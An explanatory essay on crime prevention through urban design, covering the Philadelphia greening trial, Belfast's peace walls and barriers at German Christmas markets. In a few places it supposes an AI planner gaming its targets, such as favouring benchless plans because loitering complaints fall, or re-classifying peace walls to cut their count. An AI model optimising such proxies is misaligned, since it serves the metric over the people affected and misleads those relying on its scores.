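A trial in Philadelphia did measure this. Branas, South and colleagues (2018), in *Citywide cluster randomized trial to restore blighted vacant land*, grouped 541 vacant lots into 110 clusters and randomly assigned each cluster to one of three conditions. In some clusters, contractors cleared the rubbish, planted grass and a few trees, and put up a wooden fence about a metre high. In others they only cleaned the lots, and the rest stayed as they were. The fence was a territorial cue that didn't exclude people. It made dumping harder and showed that somebody looked after the land, but it had several ungated openings so that residents could walk in.

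The table shows the change in police-recorded crime near lots that received either treatment, relative to untreated ones.

| Comparison | All crime | Gun assaults | Burglary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neighbourhoods, as assigned | −3.1% | −4.5% | −3.9% |
| Neighbourhoods below the poverty line, as assigned | −4.7% | −10.3% | −7.9% |
| Neighbourhoods below the poverty line, adjusted | −13.3% | −29.1% | −21.9% |

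The 29% fall in gun violence is the trial's best-known result, but it depends on an adjustment. Some treated lots deteriorated again, and some untreated ones improved, perhaps because an owner or neighbour cleaned them. The first two rows compare the lots as originally assigned, regardless of these changes. The last row estimates the effect of a lot actually being in the improved condition. An AI planner predicting a similar programme's results should start from 10%, and should use 29% only if the city can keep the lots in good order.

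The effect on everyday freedom seems to have been larger. People living near the greened lots reported 76% more use of outdoor space for relaxing and socialising than people near untreated lots, and were 58% less likely to say that safety concerns kept them at home. Both estimates are imprecise (the first could be anywhere from 16% to 163%). Branas and colleagues found no sign that crime had moved to the surrounding area. The work cost about $5 per square metre at first, then $0.50 for maintenance.

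Researchers who spent time in two of the neighbourhoods saw how the lots had attracted crime. Drug sellers preferred to stand in front of vacant property, where there were no residents who might call the police. When they stood in front of an occupied house, the residents or the sellers' own bosses sometimes made them move down the block to the next empty lot. Very desolate blocks were less useful to them, because police on patrol could easily spot anyone standing there. These observations support Newman's idea that people defend the space outside their own homes, and explain why the effect of greening should depend on who lives nearby.

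### Cameras

Cameras leave every route open, although some people may avoid a place where they are recorded. Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 76 studies of cameras in public places and found that crime fell by 13% on average (SecurityWorldMarket, *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought*, 2018). The largest and most consistent reductions were in car parks, though crime also fell in residential areas. Schemes did better when operators actively watched the screens than when the cameras only recorded.

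An average across such different settings is a poor predictor for any one square. A car park contains many valuable, unguarded objects, and a thief who thinks an operator is watching can leave. People in a drunken fight outside a bar think much less about the consequences. Live AI video analysis could do some of the operators' watching, but a city would still need someone to respond to alerts.

### Who gets designed out

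CPTED relies on people telling apart those who belong in a place and those who don't, which can be unfair to anyone who looks out of place. Teenagers may sit on a wall because they have nowhere else to meet. A homeless person may use a bench as a bed. Some cities have added armrests that stop people from lying down, or have removed the seats altogether. Complaints about the area may then fall because the people who slept there have moved to another street, even if nobody is safer. Removing seats also affects older people who need to sit down on the way to the shops.

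If an AI planner's security score includes complaints about loitering, plans without benches will score well, and the planner could easily learn to favor them. People without a home lose most from this, and they are also unlikely to appear in the planner's data, since surveys of residents usually leave them out.

Improvements can also cause conflict. In the Philadelphia neighbourhood where developers were building rapidly, some residents were hostile to the greening, amid racial tensions and disputes over renovations and rising property taxes. In the poorer neighbourhood, nearly everyone welcomed it. A cleaner lot may give families a place to sit, but it may also raise rents beyond what some of them can afford.

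Supporters of CPTED have answered part of this criticism. From the 1990s, Saville, Cleveland and others developed "second-generation" CPTED, which gives as much attention to whether neighbours know and trust each other as to fences and lamps. Residents help identify problems and run activities in the space. Rupp and colleagues (2025) link a community-led version to reductions in violent and firearm crime. Practice has been slower to change, at least in China. *The localization of crime prevention through environmental design in China* (Niu, Haron and colleagues, 2026) found that hardware still dominates in housing estates, parks and campuses, and that cities lack systematic ways to evaluate the results.

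Involving residents helps most when the people at risk of exclusion are residents. Teenagers on an estate can ask for a shelter and a basketball court, and may get them. But residents may also agree that rough sleepers should leave. A planner should therefore count the losses of people who use a place without living there, and find out where they would go before treating their absence as an improvement.

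### What helps against an attacker

The physical parts of CPTED carry over best to attack prevention. Newman's layout in Dayton kept cars out of streets that people could still walk through, and a market square needs much the same. Heavy planters, raised flower beds and reinforced benches can stop a vehicle if engineers design and anchor them to do so. The gaps between them can be too narrow for a car but wide enough for a wheelchair. People can also sit on these barriers or meet beside them, so they may add to everyday freedom, while a row of concrete blocks would only reduce it.

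Measures that rely on fear of being seen carry over poorly to attacks. New York's lights seem to have worked because people chose not to offend where others could see them, and an attacker who wants an audience may not be deterred in the same way. The 36% figure from New York and the 13% figure for cameras are therefore no better guides to attack risk than Liverpool's 37% for alley gates.

Surveillance may still help before an attack. A stallholder who is in a square every day might notice someone who visits several times to study its barriers. Whether she reports him depends partly on whether she trusts the police and her neighbours. Pina-Sánchez and Loader point out that people in cohesive neighbourhoods report more crime, so the social side of CPTED could be more useful here than street lighting. No trial has shown this for attacks, and encouraging reports would do harm if people started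 reporting every stranger who takes photographs.

Side streets can help burglars get away, but a crowd in the square would need them to escape an attack. A planner that has learned from burglary data might therefore close them.

Using planters and benches as barriers can also lower the cost of protection, because a city often needs them anyway. Suppose the market square is due for new ones, and versions strong enough to stop a lorry would cost an extra €10,000 a year. Under the assumptions used for the seasonal barriers in Plan B, the break-even probability falls from 1 in 100 a year to 1 in 5,000. That is still higher than the average risk at a German Christmas market, about 1 in 15,000, but within that estimate's range of uncertainty.

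## Belfast's peace walls

Northern Ireland's peace walls are barriers between Catholic and Protestant areas, and most are in Belfast. The authorities built them to stop attacks over religion and politics, so they bear more directly on collective security than a gate against burglars does. The first went up more than half a century ago, and researchers have since measured some of the resulting losses of movement and contact, which planners elsewhere have to guess. They know much less about how many attacks the walls prevented.

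### How temporary barriers became permanent

Most Catholics in Northern Ireland have been nationalists, who want a united Ireland, and most Protestants have been unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom. In August 1969, during fighting between the two groups in west Belfast, a crowd burned down much of Bombay Street, a Catholic street next to the Protestant Shankill area. *Attitudes to Peace Walls* (Byrne, Gormley Heenan and Robinson, 2012) describes how the British Army built the first peace wall that September as a temporary response to the disorder.

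In April 1971 Anthony Hewins, a British Foreign Office official who sat on a committee of the Northern Ireland Parliament, wrote a minority report against making the walls permanent. He warned that if they stayed up, they would still be there in 50 years, according to Mr. Ulster's *Building Trust* (2026), an account of a public discussion in Belfast.

During the three decades of violence that followed, known as the Troubles, brick and steel replaced the makeshift barriers. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 ended most of the killing, but more walls went up. The BBC's *Northern Ireland peace walls 'still needed'* gives 22 walls at the time of the agreement and 48 by 2012. Some of that increase could come from changes in how people counted, but the Department of Justice's *Interfaces Programme* (2021) confirms that building continued. Disputes over parades led to new barriers in the towns of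 Portadown and Lurgan in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The last wall went up in 2008, in the grounds of a primary school that teaches Catholic and Protestant children together.

A wall is easier to put up than to take down. After a riot, frightened residents want protection quickly, and officials can provide a wall. Anyone who later removes it risks being blamed for the next broken window, even if the wall would not have prevented it.

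### The promise to remove them by 2023

The number of walls depends on what counts as one. In 2012 the Belfast Interface Project, a community organisation, listed 99 in the city, while the British government's figure was 48. The Irish News' *What is a peace wall or peace line?* (2023) explains that officials counted a barrier only if a public body had built it to prevent violence between the communities. The project also included private barriers, and it sometimes counted sections separately where officials counted one long wall.

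"Wall" is also a loose term. *'When the walls come tumbling down'*, by Dixon, Tredoux and colleagues, categorises the 97 barriers that the project found in Belfast in 2017. Only 32 included a wall. The rest were fences, gates and strips of empty land. An AI planner would need to know which barriers people can see or walk through, and at what times of day.

In May 2013 the Northern Ireland Executive, the devolved government, promised to remove all the barriers by 2023, but it missed the target by a long way. The Department of Justice's *Legacy interface removed after community collaboration* (2025) gives the newest official count. Of the 59 structures the department took over in 2010, a third had gone by January 2025, a third were smaller or lower, and a third were still a "work in progress". At that pace of about 20 removals in 15 years, removing the other 40 would take until the 2050s. More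 than 20 miles of walls remain, according to The Irish Post's *Peace wall removed in Armagh after 27 years*.

The Detail's *Flaws exposed in plan to remove Northern Ireland’s peace walls* found that the target of removing "all" the walls left out 21 structures. The collapse of the devolved government in January 2017 slowed the work. Vicky Cosstick, who has written a book about the walls, called the promise "meaningless" in Belfast Media's *McGuinness Robinson talking through their hats in peaceline removal pledge*.

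The Executive's promise to remove the walls by 2023 also conflicted with its promise that no wall would come down without the consent of the people living beside it. Where residents still wanted their wall in 2023, the government could not keep both promises, and it kept the one on consent.

### What the walls prevented

A wall can stop some attacks. A crowd can't run through it, and a high fence on top catches many thrown stones and bottles. But a wall does little against a gunman who drives round by the main road or a bomb in the city centre. Much of the killing in the Troubles happened in these ways, so even a very effective wall would have prevented only part of it.

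Mesev, Shirlow and Downs (2009) mapped the violent deaths in Belfast between 1966 and 2007. Dixon and colleagues cite the study's finding that these deaths happened an average of 517 metres from the nearest wall. Belfast is a compact city, so we can't tell whether that is unusually close without knowing how far from a wall the average resident lived.

Deaths could cluster near the walls even if the walls worked, because the authorities built them where the violence was worst. A map of walls can therefore mislead in the same way as a map of gates. Suppose one street has 40 attacks a year and another has 5, and a wall halves the attacks in the first street to 20. A map made afterwards would still show four times as many attacks beside the wall as in the other street, although the wall prevented 20 a year. Planners could also make the opposite mistake, as with the Los Angeles street closures,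 and credit a wall built after an unusually bad year with a fall in attacks that would have happened anyway.

A map that combines all the deaths with all the walls can also show deaths beside walls that did not yet exist. If the BBC's figures are roughly right, more than half of the walls standing in 2012 were built after the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, so they cannot have prevented or caused the deaths of the 1970s.

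To separate cause from effect, researchers would need to compare the violence at each boundary before and after its wall went up, and compare these boundaries with similar ones that never got a wall. Maguire, French and O'Reilly (2016) note in *Residential segregation, dividing walls and mental health* that many Catholic and Protestant areas meet without a peace wall, and that in some places a widened road or a motorway separates them instead.

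Some walls may attract minor violence. Maguire and colleagues describe them as a focal point for low-level trouble that may not appear in crime figures. A wall shows young people where the other side begins, and it lets them throw things with less risk of a fight. Byrne and colleagues cite research by Leonard and McKnight in which young people thought the walls did little to reduce violence. But a stone thrown over a wall is usually less dangerous than a crowd in the street, so a wall could increase incidents and still reduce the harm.

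As in Belfast, but on a larger scale, it is hard to separate the effect of Baghdad's walls from other causes. In 2007 American forces began to put concrete walls around neighbourhoods to keep out death squads and car bombs, and in 2008 they walled off part of Sadr City. Killings fell steeply, but in 2007 the United States also sent about 30,000 more troops to Iraq, many Sunni fighters changed sides, and the largest Shia militia declared a ceasefire.

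Killings had also already driven many people out of Baghdad's mixed districts. *Baghdad Nights* (Agnew et al., 2008) used satellite images of the city's lights and found that Sunni districts had become darker before the extra troops could have had much effect. It concluded that violence fell partly because few potential victims were left there. *Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012) rejected that explanation for Iraq as a whole and credited the extra troops and the Sunni fighters together. Neither study isolates the effect of the walls, and Baghdad's walls came with soldiers and checkpoints, so an AI planner should not take a figure for r, the share of attack risk removed, from either city.

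### Where people in north Belfast go

The evidence on movement is much better. In *Networks of (Dis)connection*, Davies, Dixon and colleagues asked people across north Belfast to install a phone app that recorded their position every four seconds for up to two weeks. This gave the researchers 6,158 journeys and stops from 184 people, about equally Catholic and Protestant.

The researchers labelled each street as belonging to the person's own community, the other community or neither. They separated main roads from side streets, which they defined as clusters of small residential streets that people can walk between without crossing a main road or a barrier. They included only time on the move, so an hour in a shop didn't count.

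About a fifth of the participants never entered the other community's space. Less than 2% of all movement was in the other community's side streets. The differences below are rough estimates from the researchers' statistical model for people who did go outside their own areas.

| Type of street | Time in mixed areas, compared with own areas | Time in the other community's areas, compared with own areas |
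|---|---|---|
| Main roads | 25% less | 37% less |
| Side streets | 59% less | 85% less |

The model accounts for which kinds of street are near each person's home, so distance alone doesn't explain the pattern. The two communities share the main roads to some extent, particularly in cars, but hardly ever walk down each other's residential streets. Earlier research suggested that women cross the divide more freely than men, but Davies and colleagues found no sign of this.

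Most of the exceptions had an obvious purpose. Tracks in one Protestant area came from people going to and from a Catholic girls' primary school at the start and end of the day. People also mixed more around a grammar school that takes pupils from both communities. A school or clinic that both sides need may therefore encourage more movement than a new footpath with no particular destination.

The study measures the effect of separation as a whole, and the walls are only one part of that separation. They plainly matter in some places, such as Berwick Road, where a 650-metre fence now cuts through a road that once connected two neighbourhoods. But people also avoid streets they could easily walk into, because flags, murals and painted kerbs mark those streets as the other community's. If the fence were removed, many residents would probably still turn back at the same point.

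The tracks also show a flaw in the common practice of measuring social contact from census figures. A peace wall runs through one census area in north Belfast where both Catholics and Protestants live, and nobody can get from one half to the other without leaving the area. An AI planner that scored contact from census figures would rate this area as one of the best integrated in the city.

### Health beside the walls

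Maguire and colleagues linked the medical records of 1.3 million adults, nearly everyone in Northern Ireland aged 18 to 74, to where they lived. They looked for people who had received at least three prescriptions for antidepressants, or at least three for anti-anxiety drugs, between October 2008 and September 2010.

All the walls were in the poorest two fifths of areas, so the researchers compared people near a wall only with other people in those areas. That left about 522,000 people, of whom 18,719 lived in the same small census area as a wall. After adjustment for age, sex, crime and whether the area was urban, their odds of receiving antidepressants were 1.19 times as high as in deprived areas without walls, and their odds of receiving anti-anxiety drugs were 1.39 times as high. For people slightly further from a wall, the figures were 1.17 and 1.24, so anxiety seems to rise closer to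 the wall, while depression hardly changes with distance.

The researchers also measured how unevenly Catholics and Protestants were spread within each area. Once they accounted for poverty, people in highly segregated areas were no more likely to take antidepressants than anyone else, and the difference for anti-anxiety drugs was tiny at most. Living mainly among one's own community therefore doesn't seem to harm mental health much, but something about living next to a wall might.

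Something other than the wall could easily explain the poorer mental health of people who live near it. People at these boundaries live with more tension and more derelict buildings, and many remember the worst of the Troubles. The study observed everyone over a single period, so it cannot show whether their health was better before the wall went up. The wall might even be protecting them, and Maguire and colleagues say that mental health could get worse if it came down.

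Poverty may also explain more of the difference than the adjusted figures suggest, because leaving out richer areas did not make the two groups equally poor. About 87% of people near walls lived in the poorest fifth of areas, compared with about 44% of people in the deprived areas without walls. By the study's own estimates of how prescriptions rise with deprivation, this gap could raise the odds of being prescribed antidepressants by roughly 10% and anxiolytics by roughly 14%, leaving differences of about 9% and 22%. Those are still a reason for concern, but a planner that entered 19% and 39% as the harm to health from building a wall would be treating a correlation as an effect and probably exaggerating its size.

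### What residents want

Surveys since 2012 have asked people who live near the walls what should happen to them.

| Year | Residents | Want the wall down now | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 840 | 14% | 44% want it down later; 22% want no change |
| 2015 | 1,021 | 14% | 35% want it down later; 30% want no change |
| 2017 | Six local areas | 13% | Most say better security would change minds |
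| 2019 | 637 in six local areas | 19% | 76% want it down within a generation or two |

Support for removing the walls fell between 2012 and 2015, just after the government had promised to remove them all. In *Public Attitudes to Peace Walls (2015)*, Byrne, Gormley-Heenan and colleagues link the fall to a difficult few years in which loyalists (militant unionists) protested over the flying of the British flag at Belfast City Hall, and a dispute over a parade led to riots. A government can lose residents' consent to removing a wall because of events unrelated to the wall.

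The 76% in 2019 is not comparable with the 49% who wanted the wall down now or later in 2015. The earlier surveys went by post to randomly chosen addresses, while the International Fund for Ireland, which pays for community work on removing the walls, ran the 2017 and 2019 surveys in the areas where it was doing that work. The questions also differed. The Irish Times' *Increasing numbers want NI peace walls removed within a generation* reports that the 76% wanted removal within the lifetime of their children or grandchildren, and someone could agree with that but still object to removal within a year. Only the rise from 13% to 19% in support for removal now, which the BBC's *Peace walls* reports, compares similar surveys.

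A youth worker was still quoting the 2019 result in October 2026, at the event that Mr. Ulster describes. The figure was seven years old by then and may have been out of date, since opinion had shifted considerably in just the three years after 2012.

People who live further from the walls are keener on removing them, which is easier to favour when any violence would affect someone else. In the 2012 survey, 69% of residents near the walls thought they were still necessary because of possible violence, but only 38% of the general population did. ARK (2019), a social research centre, found that 25% of the general population wanted the walls down now, 14% wanted no change and 28% couldn't choose.

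### Why people want to keep them

Safety is the main reason for keeping the walls. One resident told the BBC's *Northern Ireland interfaces*, "Without that wall they'd be in at my back door". In the 2015 survey, 61% said their nearest wall helped them feel safer. If it came down, a fifth expected constant antisocial behaviour and sectarian violence, and about one in ten said they would move house. Nearly half worried that the police could not keep order without it.

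Memories of an attack can last for decades. Mr. Ulster reports that Alan Stewart, who works on wall removals at the Department of Justice, described two neighbours during a recent consultation. Someone had broken the older one's windows 25 years earlier, and that resident would not let anyone touch the wall. The other had moved in recently and did not know that the large structure behind the garden was a peace wall.

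Protestants are more likely than Catholics to want to keep the walls. In 2015, 44% of Protestants wanted things left as they were, compared with 23% of Catholics. Violence is only part of the reason. The Catholic population near the walls has been growing, and 29% of Protestants thought their community would disappear without the wall, compared with 8% of Catholics. Protestants were also more than twice as likely to say they needed the wall to celebrate their culture freely. For these residents, the wall protects some of the celebration and social contact that it takes away from others.

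Many people also doubt that they would gain much from removal. In the 2015 survey, more than half of the Protestants and a quarter of the Catholics said the peace process had brought their area no benefit at all, and hardly anyone had seen an economic benefit. A resident who expects no new jobs or services after the wall goes has little reason to accept even a small risk of violence. Only 23% thought the wall made it harder to reach health, education or leisure services, and only 21% thought it made people feel trapped, down from 41% for both in 2012. The walls had barely changed in those three years, so people's answers must depend on more than the walls themselves.

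Dixon and colleagues examined these attitudes more closely in a survey of 488 people in north Belfast, half Catholic and half Protestant. They asked about fear of attack, threats to culture, and good and bad experiences with the other community. They also measured how far each person lived from a wall. The table shows how strongly each factor correlated with support for removing the walls.

| What the researchers measured | Correlation with support for removal |
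|---|---|
| Fear for personal safety | −0.47 |
| Friendly contact with the other community | +0.36 |
| Feeling that the other community threatens one's culture | −0.32 |
| Hostile contact with the other community | −0.26 |
| Distance from the nearest wall | +0.23 |

Fear for safety matters most in residents' opposition to removing the walls. A sense of cultural threat also correlates with opposition, but it added little once the researchers had accounted for fear of attack. A city that wants residents to agree to a removal should therefore probably start with strong windows, quick policing and help for victims of attacks before giving speeches about a shared future.

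### How walls and fear keep each other going

A wall makes residents less likely to meet the people on the other side. Those who never meet them judge them by memories, rumours and the occasional stone thrown over the wall, so they have little reason to become less afraid. Their fear makes the wall seem necessary, so it stays up, and their children also grow up without meeting anyone from the other side.

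Evidence supports each part of this loop. In 2015, 42% of residents never had any contact with the community across their nearest wall, although half often met people from the other community elsewhere. Caitlyn McKissock, who led a panel at the event Mr. Ulster describes, did not go through the gates at Cupar Way, near the original 1969 wall, until 2023, when a youth programme took her. In the survey by Dixon and colleagues, people with more friendly contact were less afraid, and people who were less afraid were more willing to see the walls removed.

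Contact seems to matter most for people living near a wall. Support for removal dropped sharply the closer people with little friendly contact lived to one. Distance made very little difference among those with moderate or frequent contact, so living beside a wall doesn't necessarily make people want to keep it.

All of these findings come from one-time surveys, so the cause could also run the other way. People who aren't afraid will find it easier to make friends across the divide, so the friendships may result from feeling safe. The GPS tracks add to this doubt, because people avoid the other community's streets even where no wall stops them. Fear could sustain most of the separation, with the walls adding only a little.

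Residents also misjudge each other. In 2015, 36% said that they personally wanted their wall removed, but only 18% thought most people in their own community did, and 15% thought so of the community on the other side. If people keep quiet because they believe their neighbours disagree, a wall can outlast the wish for it. (Some may also have given the interviewers or the form a more liberal answer than they would give next door.)

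A year without an attack doesn't show whether a wall is still needed. One resident can conclude that the wall works and another that nobody needs it any more, and the police figures will fit both explanations for as long as the wall stays shut.

An AI planner could easily fall into the same circular reasoning, because the wall helps to produce both the attack and crossing numbers used to judge it. The planner would find few attacks near the wall and give it a high security score. It would also get a low count of crossings from a sensor at the gate and conclude that hardly anyone wanted to cross and that the wall barely limited people's freedom. The planner would do better to count how many people used to cross, or how many cross similar boundaries without walls, and to ask residents where they would go if they could.

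The loop can also run in reverse. In upper north Belfast, two thirds of residents had only irregular contact across the wall in 2017, but by 2019 two thirds had regular contact, according to The Irish Times' *Peace Walls*. One resident said that people were meeting their neighbours and "realising that they're not all aliens, on both sides". Talk of removing barriers also increased. The area had a funded programme to bring people together, but without a comparison area nobody can tell how much of the change the programme caused.

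Contact can also increase fear. In north Belfast, hostile encounters had a stronger correlation with fear (0.55) than friendly ones had with feeling safe (0.32). People nearest the walls had the most hostile encounters and the fewest friendly ones. If a city opens a gate and the first people through it are teenagers looking for a fight, residents will be more afraid. Planners should therefore consider who will use the gate first, and for what purpose.

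### How some of the walls came down

The Department of Justice now tries to get as much agreement as it can from people on both sides before it changes a wall. It maps the history of each site, assesses the risk with the police and talks first to those who live closest. But residents disagree about what their consent means. In 2015, 26% said a majority was enough, 25% said the people most affected should decide, and 38% said everybody in the community had to agree, which means that one neighbour whose windows had been broken could keep the wall up for everyone.

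The successful cases took years of preparation. On the Crumlin Road, the Northern Ireland Housing Executive, which runs public housing, built an eight-foot brick wall in the 1980s to protect new family homes. After a long series of talks within and between the communities, it replaced the wall with railings and decorative panels in February 2016. In Ligoniel, on the northern edge of the city, officials kept in regular contact with the most affected residents for a year before taking down a 290-metre barrier in 2020.

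Residents often got something they wanted when a barrier came down. The removal at Serpentine Road was part of rebuilding a play park, which the council reopened in 2019. In Portadown, a three-metre metal barrier came down after standing beside derelict land for 27 years. Groups on both sides supported the removal, including a lodge of the Orange Order, a Protestant organisation. A developer now plans to build on the site. Bryan has suggested a more ambitious project at Cupar Way, where the city could uncover the River Farset beneath the wall and put a park around it.

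The department also offers what it calls an aftercare package. It fits reinforced glass in nearby homes where the risk justifies it, and for three years after a removal it pays to repair any damage from sectarian attacks. This addresses the strongest fear in the north Belfast survey and moves some of the risk from residents to the government. The Irish Times reported in 2019 that a lack of suitable packages was holding back removals.

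At Hillman Court in north Belfast, the department planned to replace an old fence with an ordinary garden wall and a separate mesh fence that workers could remove once residents felt ready. The Inverness Courier's *Progress at five peace wall sites in Northern Ireland* reports that garden walls and new fencing later replaced the peace fence there. Because the mesh was easy to remove, residents could agree to replace the old fence without committing to the mesh's removal.

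Some improvements to a peace wall don't let people through. A new railing gives a better view of the other side, but it may block the same path as the old wall. The department can also "re-classify" a barrier, such as by handing it to a landowner as an ordinary perimeter fence. This can be sensible if the barrier now serves only that purpose. But if a city told an AI planner to reduce the number of peace walls, re-classifying them would be the easiest way to do it, even though it would not shorten anyone's walk.

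The department's tests of success include less violence and more contact between communities, but its case studies mostly describe what workers built and who agreed to it. Maguire and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that removing walls would let researchers compare people's health before and after. Researchers could now do this for prescriptions, police reports and journeys at about 20 sites. They would have to choose the comparison sites carefully, because the first walls to come down were probably the ones people were least afraid to lose.

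## Festivals and markets behind barriers

The barriers around a Christmas market usually stay up for only a few weeks, unlike Belfast's walls, which have stood for decades, and they mainly affect how festive the market feels. German market organisers have been adding protection since the attack on a Berlin market in 2016.

### What failed at Magdeburg

On 20 December 2024 a man drove a rented car through Magdeburg's Christmas market for about a minute, killing six people and injuring more than 300. He got past the concrete blocks around the market through a gap about six metres wide, which the planners had left for ambulances and evacuation. German news outlets later reported that the security plan called for steel chains between the blocks and a police van to close off the access, but that the chains were missing and the van was parked in the wrong place.

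An AI planner that checked only the drawings could therefore have given the market a high security score. How much the barriers reduced the risk depended on somebody putting up a chain and parking a van correctly every day, and nobody can tell from a drawing whether that will happen.

Drivers have found similar openings elsewhere. In New Orleans on 1 January 2025, a man drove onto the pavement to get round a police car and killed 14 people on Bourbon Street, where the city was replacing faulty bollards. In Liverpool that May, a driver who was not a terrorist followed an ambulance through a roadblock that police had lifted to let it reach a patient, and injured more than 130 people at a football parade. A city can't close such openings permanently, because ambulances need to get in. It can install a gate and pay someone to operate it, but it then relies on that person.

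The state administration of Saxony-Anhalt objected to Magdeburg's new security plan for its 2025 Christmas market, and the city had to strengthen the plan before the market could open. ntv's *Weihnachtsmarkt Magdeburg* (2026) reports that the 2026 market opened on 23 November but the closures started in early November. A planner that counted only the days the market was open would miss the earlier disruption to people who live and work nearby.

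Karlsruhe bought 13 more bollards, and Reutlingen put a double row of concrete blocks behind its mobile barriers, according to Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Erhöhte Gefährdung?* (2026). Freiburg bought more barriers too, but a city spokeswoman said complete protection was impossible because the market is spread across a city centre that stays open. That admission is useful because an AI planner will recommend closing the centre if its minimum security requirement can be met only by sealing every approach. Even a sealed centre could be attacked from the air, and police in Offenburg now plan for drones.

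### What protection costs, and who pays

Berlin spent about €2.5 million in 2018 on barriers for the market on Breitscheidplatz, the site of the 2016 attack. If they last ten seasons, that is €250,000 a year, not counting the cost of setting them up, storing them and guarding the openings. Few markets need that much protection, but even modest protection can be too expensive for a small one. If barriers and guards cost €30,000 a season, a market with 500,000 visits can cover this with 6 cents per visit, while a village market with 3,000 visits would need €10.

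Towns can also cut costs. Frankfurt (Oder) has done so at its town festival and is trying to do the same at its 2026 Christmas market, according to MOZ's *Weihnachtsmarkt Frankfurt (Oder)*. ntv's *Nach Weihnachtsmarkt-Prozess* (2026) reports that Magdeburg is getting some second-hand barriers that protected the temporary courthouse used for the trial over the 2024 attack. Towns that hold their events on different dates could also share a set of barriers.

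The published figures don't show clearly how much of the rise in costs comes from security. *Weihnachtsmärkte abgesagt* (Bube, 2026) cites the newspaper *Merkur* as reporting that spending on Christmas markets and town festivals rose by an average of 44% over three years, with security now taking about a quarter of the budget. If security took a quarter before as well, three quarters of the increase went on other things, such as energy and wages. But a 2025 survey by Germany's city-marketing association reported a 44% rise in security costs alone, and the two figures may well have the same origin. If only security costs rose, and by 44%, the whole budget grew by about 8%. An organiser therefore can't tell from the 44% figure whether cheaper barriers would save an event.

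In December 2026 the German Association of Towns and Municipalities warned that more markets would close. Its chief executive, André Berghegger, said that market operators and ultimately stallholders had to pay for security on top of already high energy prices. He described cancellations so far as isolated cases but expected more in the coming years if nothing changed, according to Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Städtebund befürchtet mehr Absagen von Weihnachtsmärkten* (2026). He did not say how much of the cost came from security and how much from energy.

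Berghegger wants the federal and state governments to help pay, since he regards defence against terrorism as their job. Berlin's administrative court took a similar view when it ruled that the authorities could not make the organiser of the market at Charlottenburg Palace provide protection against terrorist attacks. A good argument for this is that an attack on a market is usually an attack on the country, and the organiser did nothing to provoke it. But if the state pays for whatever a town requests, the town has little reason to consider whether a cheaper barrier would do. A fixed grant for each event, which the organiser could top up, would partly solve this problem.

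### Which markets closed

Very few German markets have closed because of security so far. Frank Hakelberg, who runs the showmen's association quoted earlier, told Knauth that about eight markets did not take place in 2025, seldom because of security. The usual reasons, he said, were unmotivated organisers and building work. Germany has more than 3,000 markets, so eight is about one in 400. He said his association had also seen social media campaigns before recent seasons that made up claims of markets closing over security fears.

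Overath, a town near Cologne, lost its 2025 market because the local association that ran it could not pay for the required protection against attack.

The 2026 cancellations that Bube describes have a wide range of causes.

| Market | Main reason for cancelling in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kirchheim, near Munich | Business tax income fell from the usual €22 million to about €15 million |
| Geesthacht | The town released a €15,000 grant too late for the volunteers |
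| Berliner Wintertraum | The replacement site was unavailable |
| Hamburg-Dulsberg | Too few visitors; closed permanently |
| Winterhausen | Building work and uncertain traffic arrangements |
| Trimburg castle | No second escape route |
| Thannhausen | Bark beetles |

Only Trimburg's problem is about safety, and the rule there concerns evacuation rather than attacks. Security may still have contributed elsewhere. If a council has already spent its spare money on bollards, a fall in tax income will hurt more, and the council will give that fall as the reason. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Sparzwang in Städten und Gemeinden* also reports that municipalities are trimming markets because they can barely afford the higher costs.

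Each association has something to gain from its account. Berghegger's members would like the state to pay, and Hakelberg's would like customers to believe that the markets are open and safe. But their statements are compatible, because Hakelberg was describing 2025 and Berghegger was describing the years to come.

A count of cancellations doesn't include the events that shrink. A market that drops its stage, closes an hour earlier or loses the stallholders who can't pay a higher fee still counts as having taken place. An AI planner would measure festivity better by recording the number of stalls, opening hours and free performances every year, along with how many small groups apply to hold an event and then give up.

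### When protection endangers the crowd

A barrier that people have to queue behind creates a second crowd outside it. Suppose that 50 people a minute arrive at the peak, and that guards at each of four entrances search one bag every six seconds, letting 40 people through a minute. The queue grows by 10 people a minute, so after an hour 600 people are standing outside the protected area, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. A fifth search lane would roughly keep pace with arrivals, and a sixth would leave some slack. An AI planner that scored only the safety of people inside would overlook the risk to those in the queue.

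In 2017, a bomber at Manchester Arena killed 22 people in a foyer outside the ticket and bag checks, as the audience was leaving and parents were waiting to collect their children. More careful searches at the doors would not have stopped him, because he didn't need to go through them.

Barriers can also slow people on their way out. British guidance for sports grounds assumes that about 82 people a minute can pass through each metre of exit on level ground. At that rate, 5,000 people can leave a market with 12 metres of exits in about five minutes. If fences reduce the exits to 6 metres, leaving takes more than ten minutes, even if people spread out evenly between the exits. In practice people tend to leave the way they came in, so the main entrance will take even longer to clear.

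In 2010, 21 people died in a crowd crush at the Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, Germany, more than died in the Berlin and Magdeburg market attacks together. The organisers had fenced the site, and visitors had to enter and leave by the same ramp, which they reached through tunnels. *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (Helbing and Mukerji, 2012) traces the deaths to a chain of such problems, including police lines that held people back and let the density build up, and rejects mass panic as the cause. Christmas markets rarely get nearly that crowded, but an AI planner that adds fences to a large event needs to simulate how the crowd would leave, both with all exits open and with one blocked, as well as how an attacker would arrive.

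### Whether visible barriers calm people

In *Visible Counterterrorism Measures in Urban Spaces* (2016), Dalgaard-Nielsen, Laisen and Wandorf found that people's reactions to visible security measures in Denmark depended on the kind of measure and where they saw it. Critics of urban security often say that such measures frighten people by reminding them of the danger, but these results do not support that claim as a general rule.

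Research on uniformed patrols suggests that their effect on how safe people feel depends on the place. Doyle and colleagues (2016) asked people in Sweden how safe they would feel in pictured scenes with and without police, guards or police volunteers. The uniforms made people feel safer in scenes they already found unsafe, but not in scenes they found safe. In an earlier Dutch study, *Feelings of Safety* (2012), van de Veer and colleagues found that police could even make people, particularly men, feel less safe in a place that otherwise looked harmless. People who are already worried see a patrol as help, but it may be the first sign of danger to those who are not.

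If barriers work in the same way, they should reassure visitors in Magdeburg, where many people remember the attack, and do less good or some harm at a village market that nobody had thought of as a target. This is a guess, because people may react differently to bollards than to police officers, and differently on an evening out with their children than when rating pictures. A city could test it cheaply by surveying visitors at several similar markets, and people who stayed at home, before and after the barriers change.

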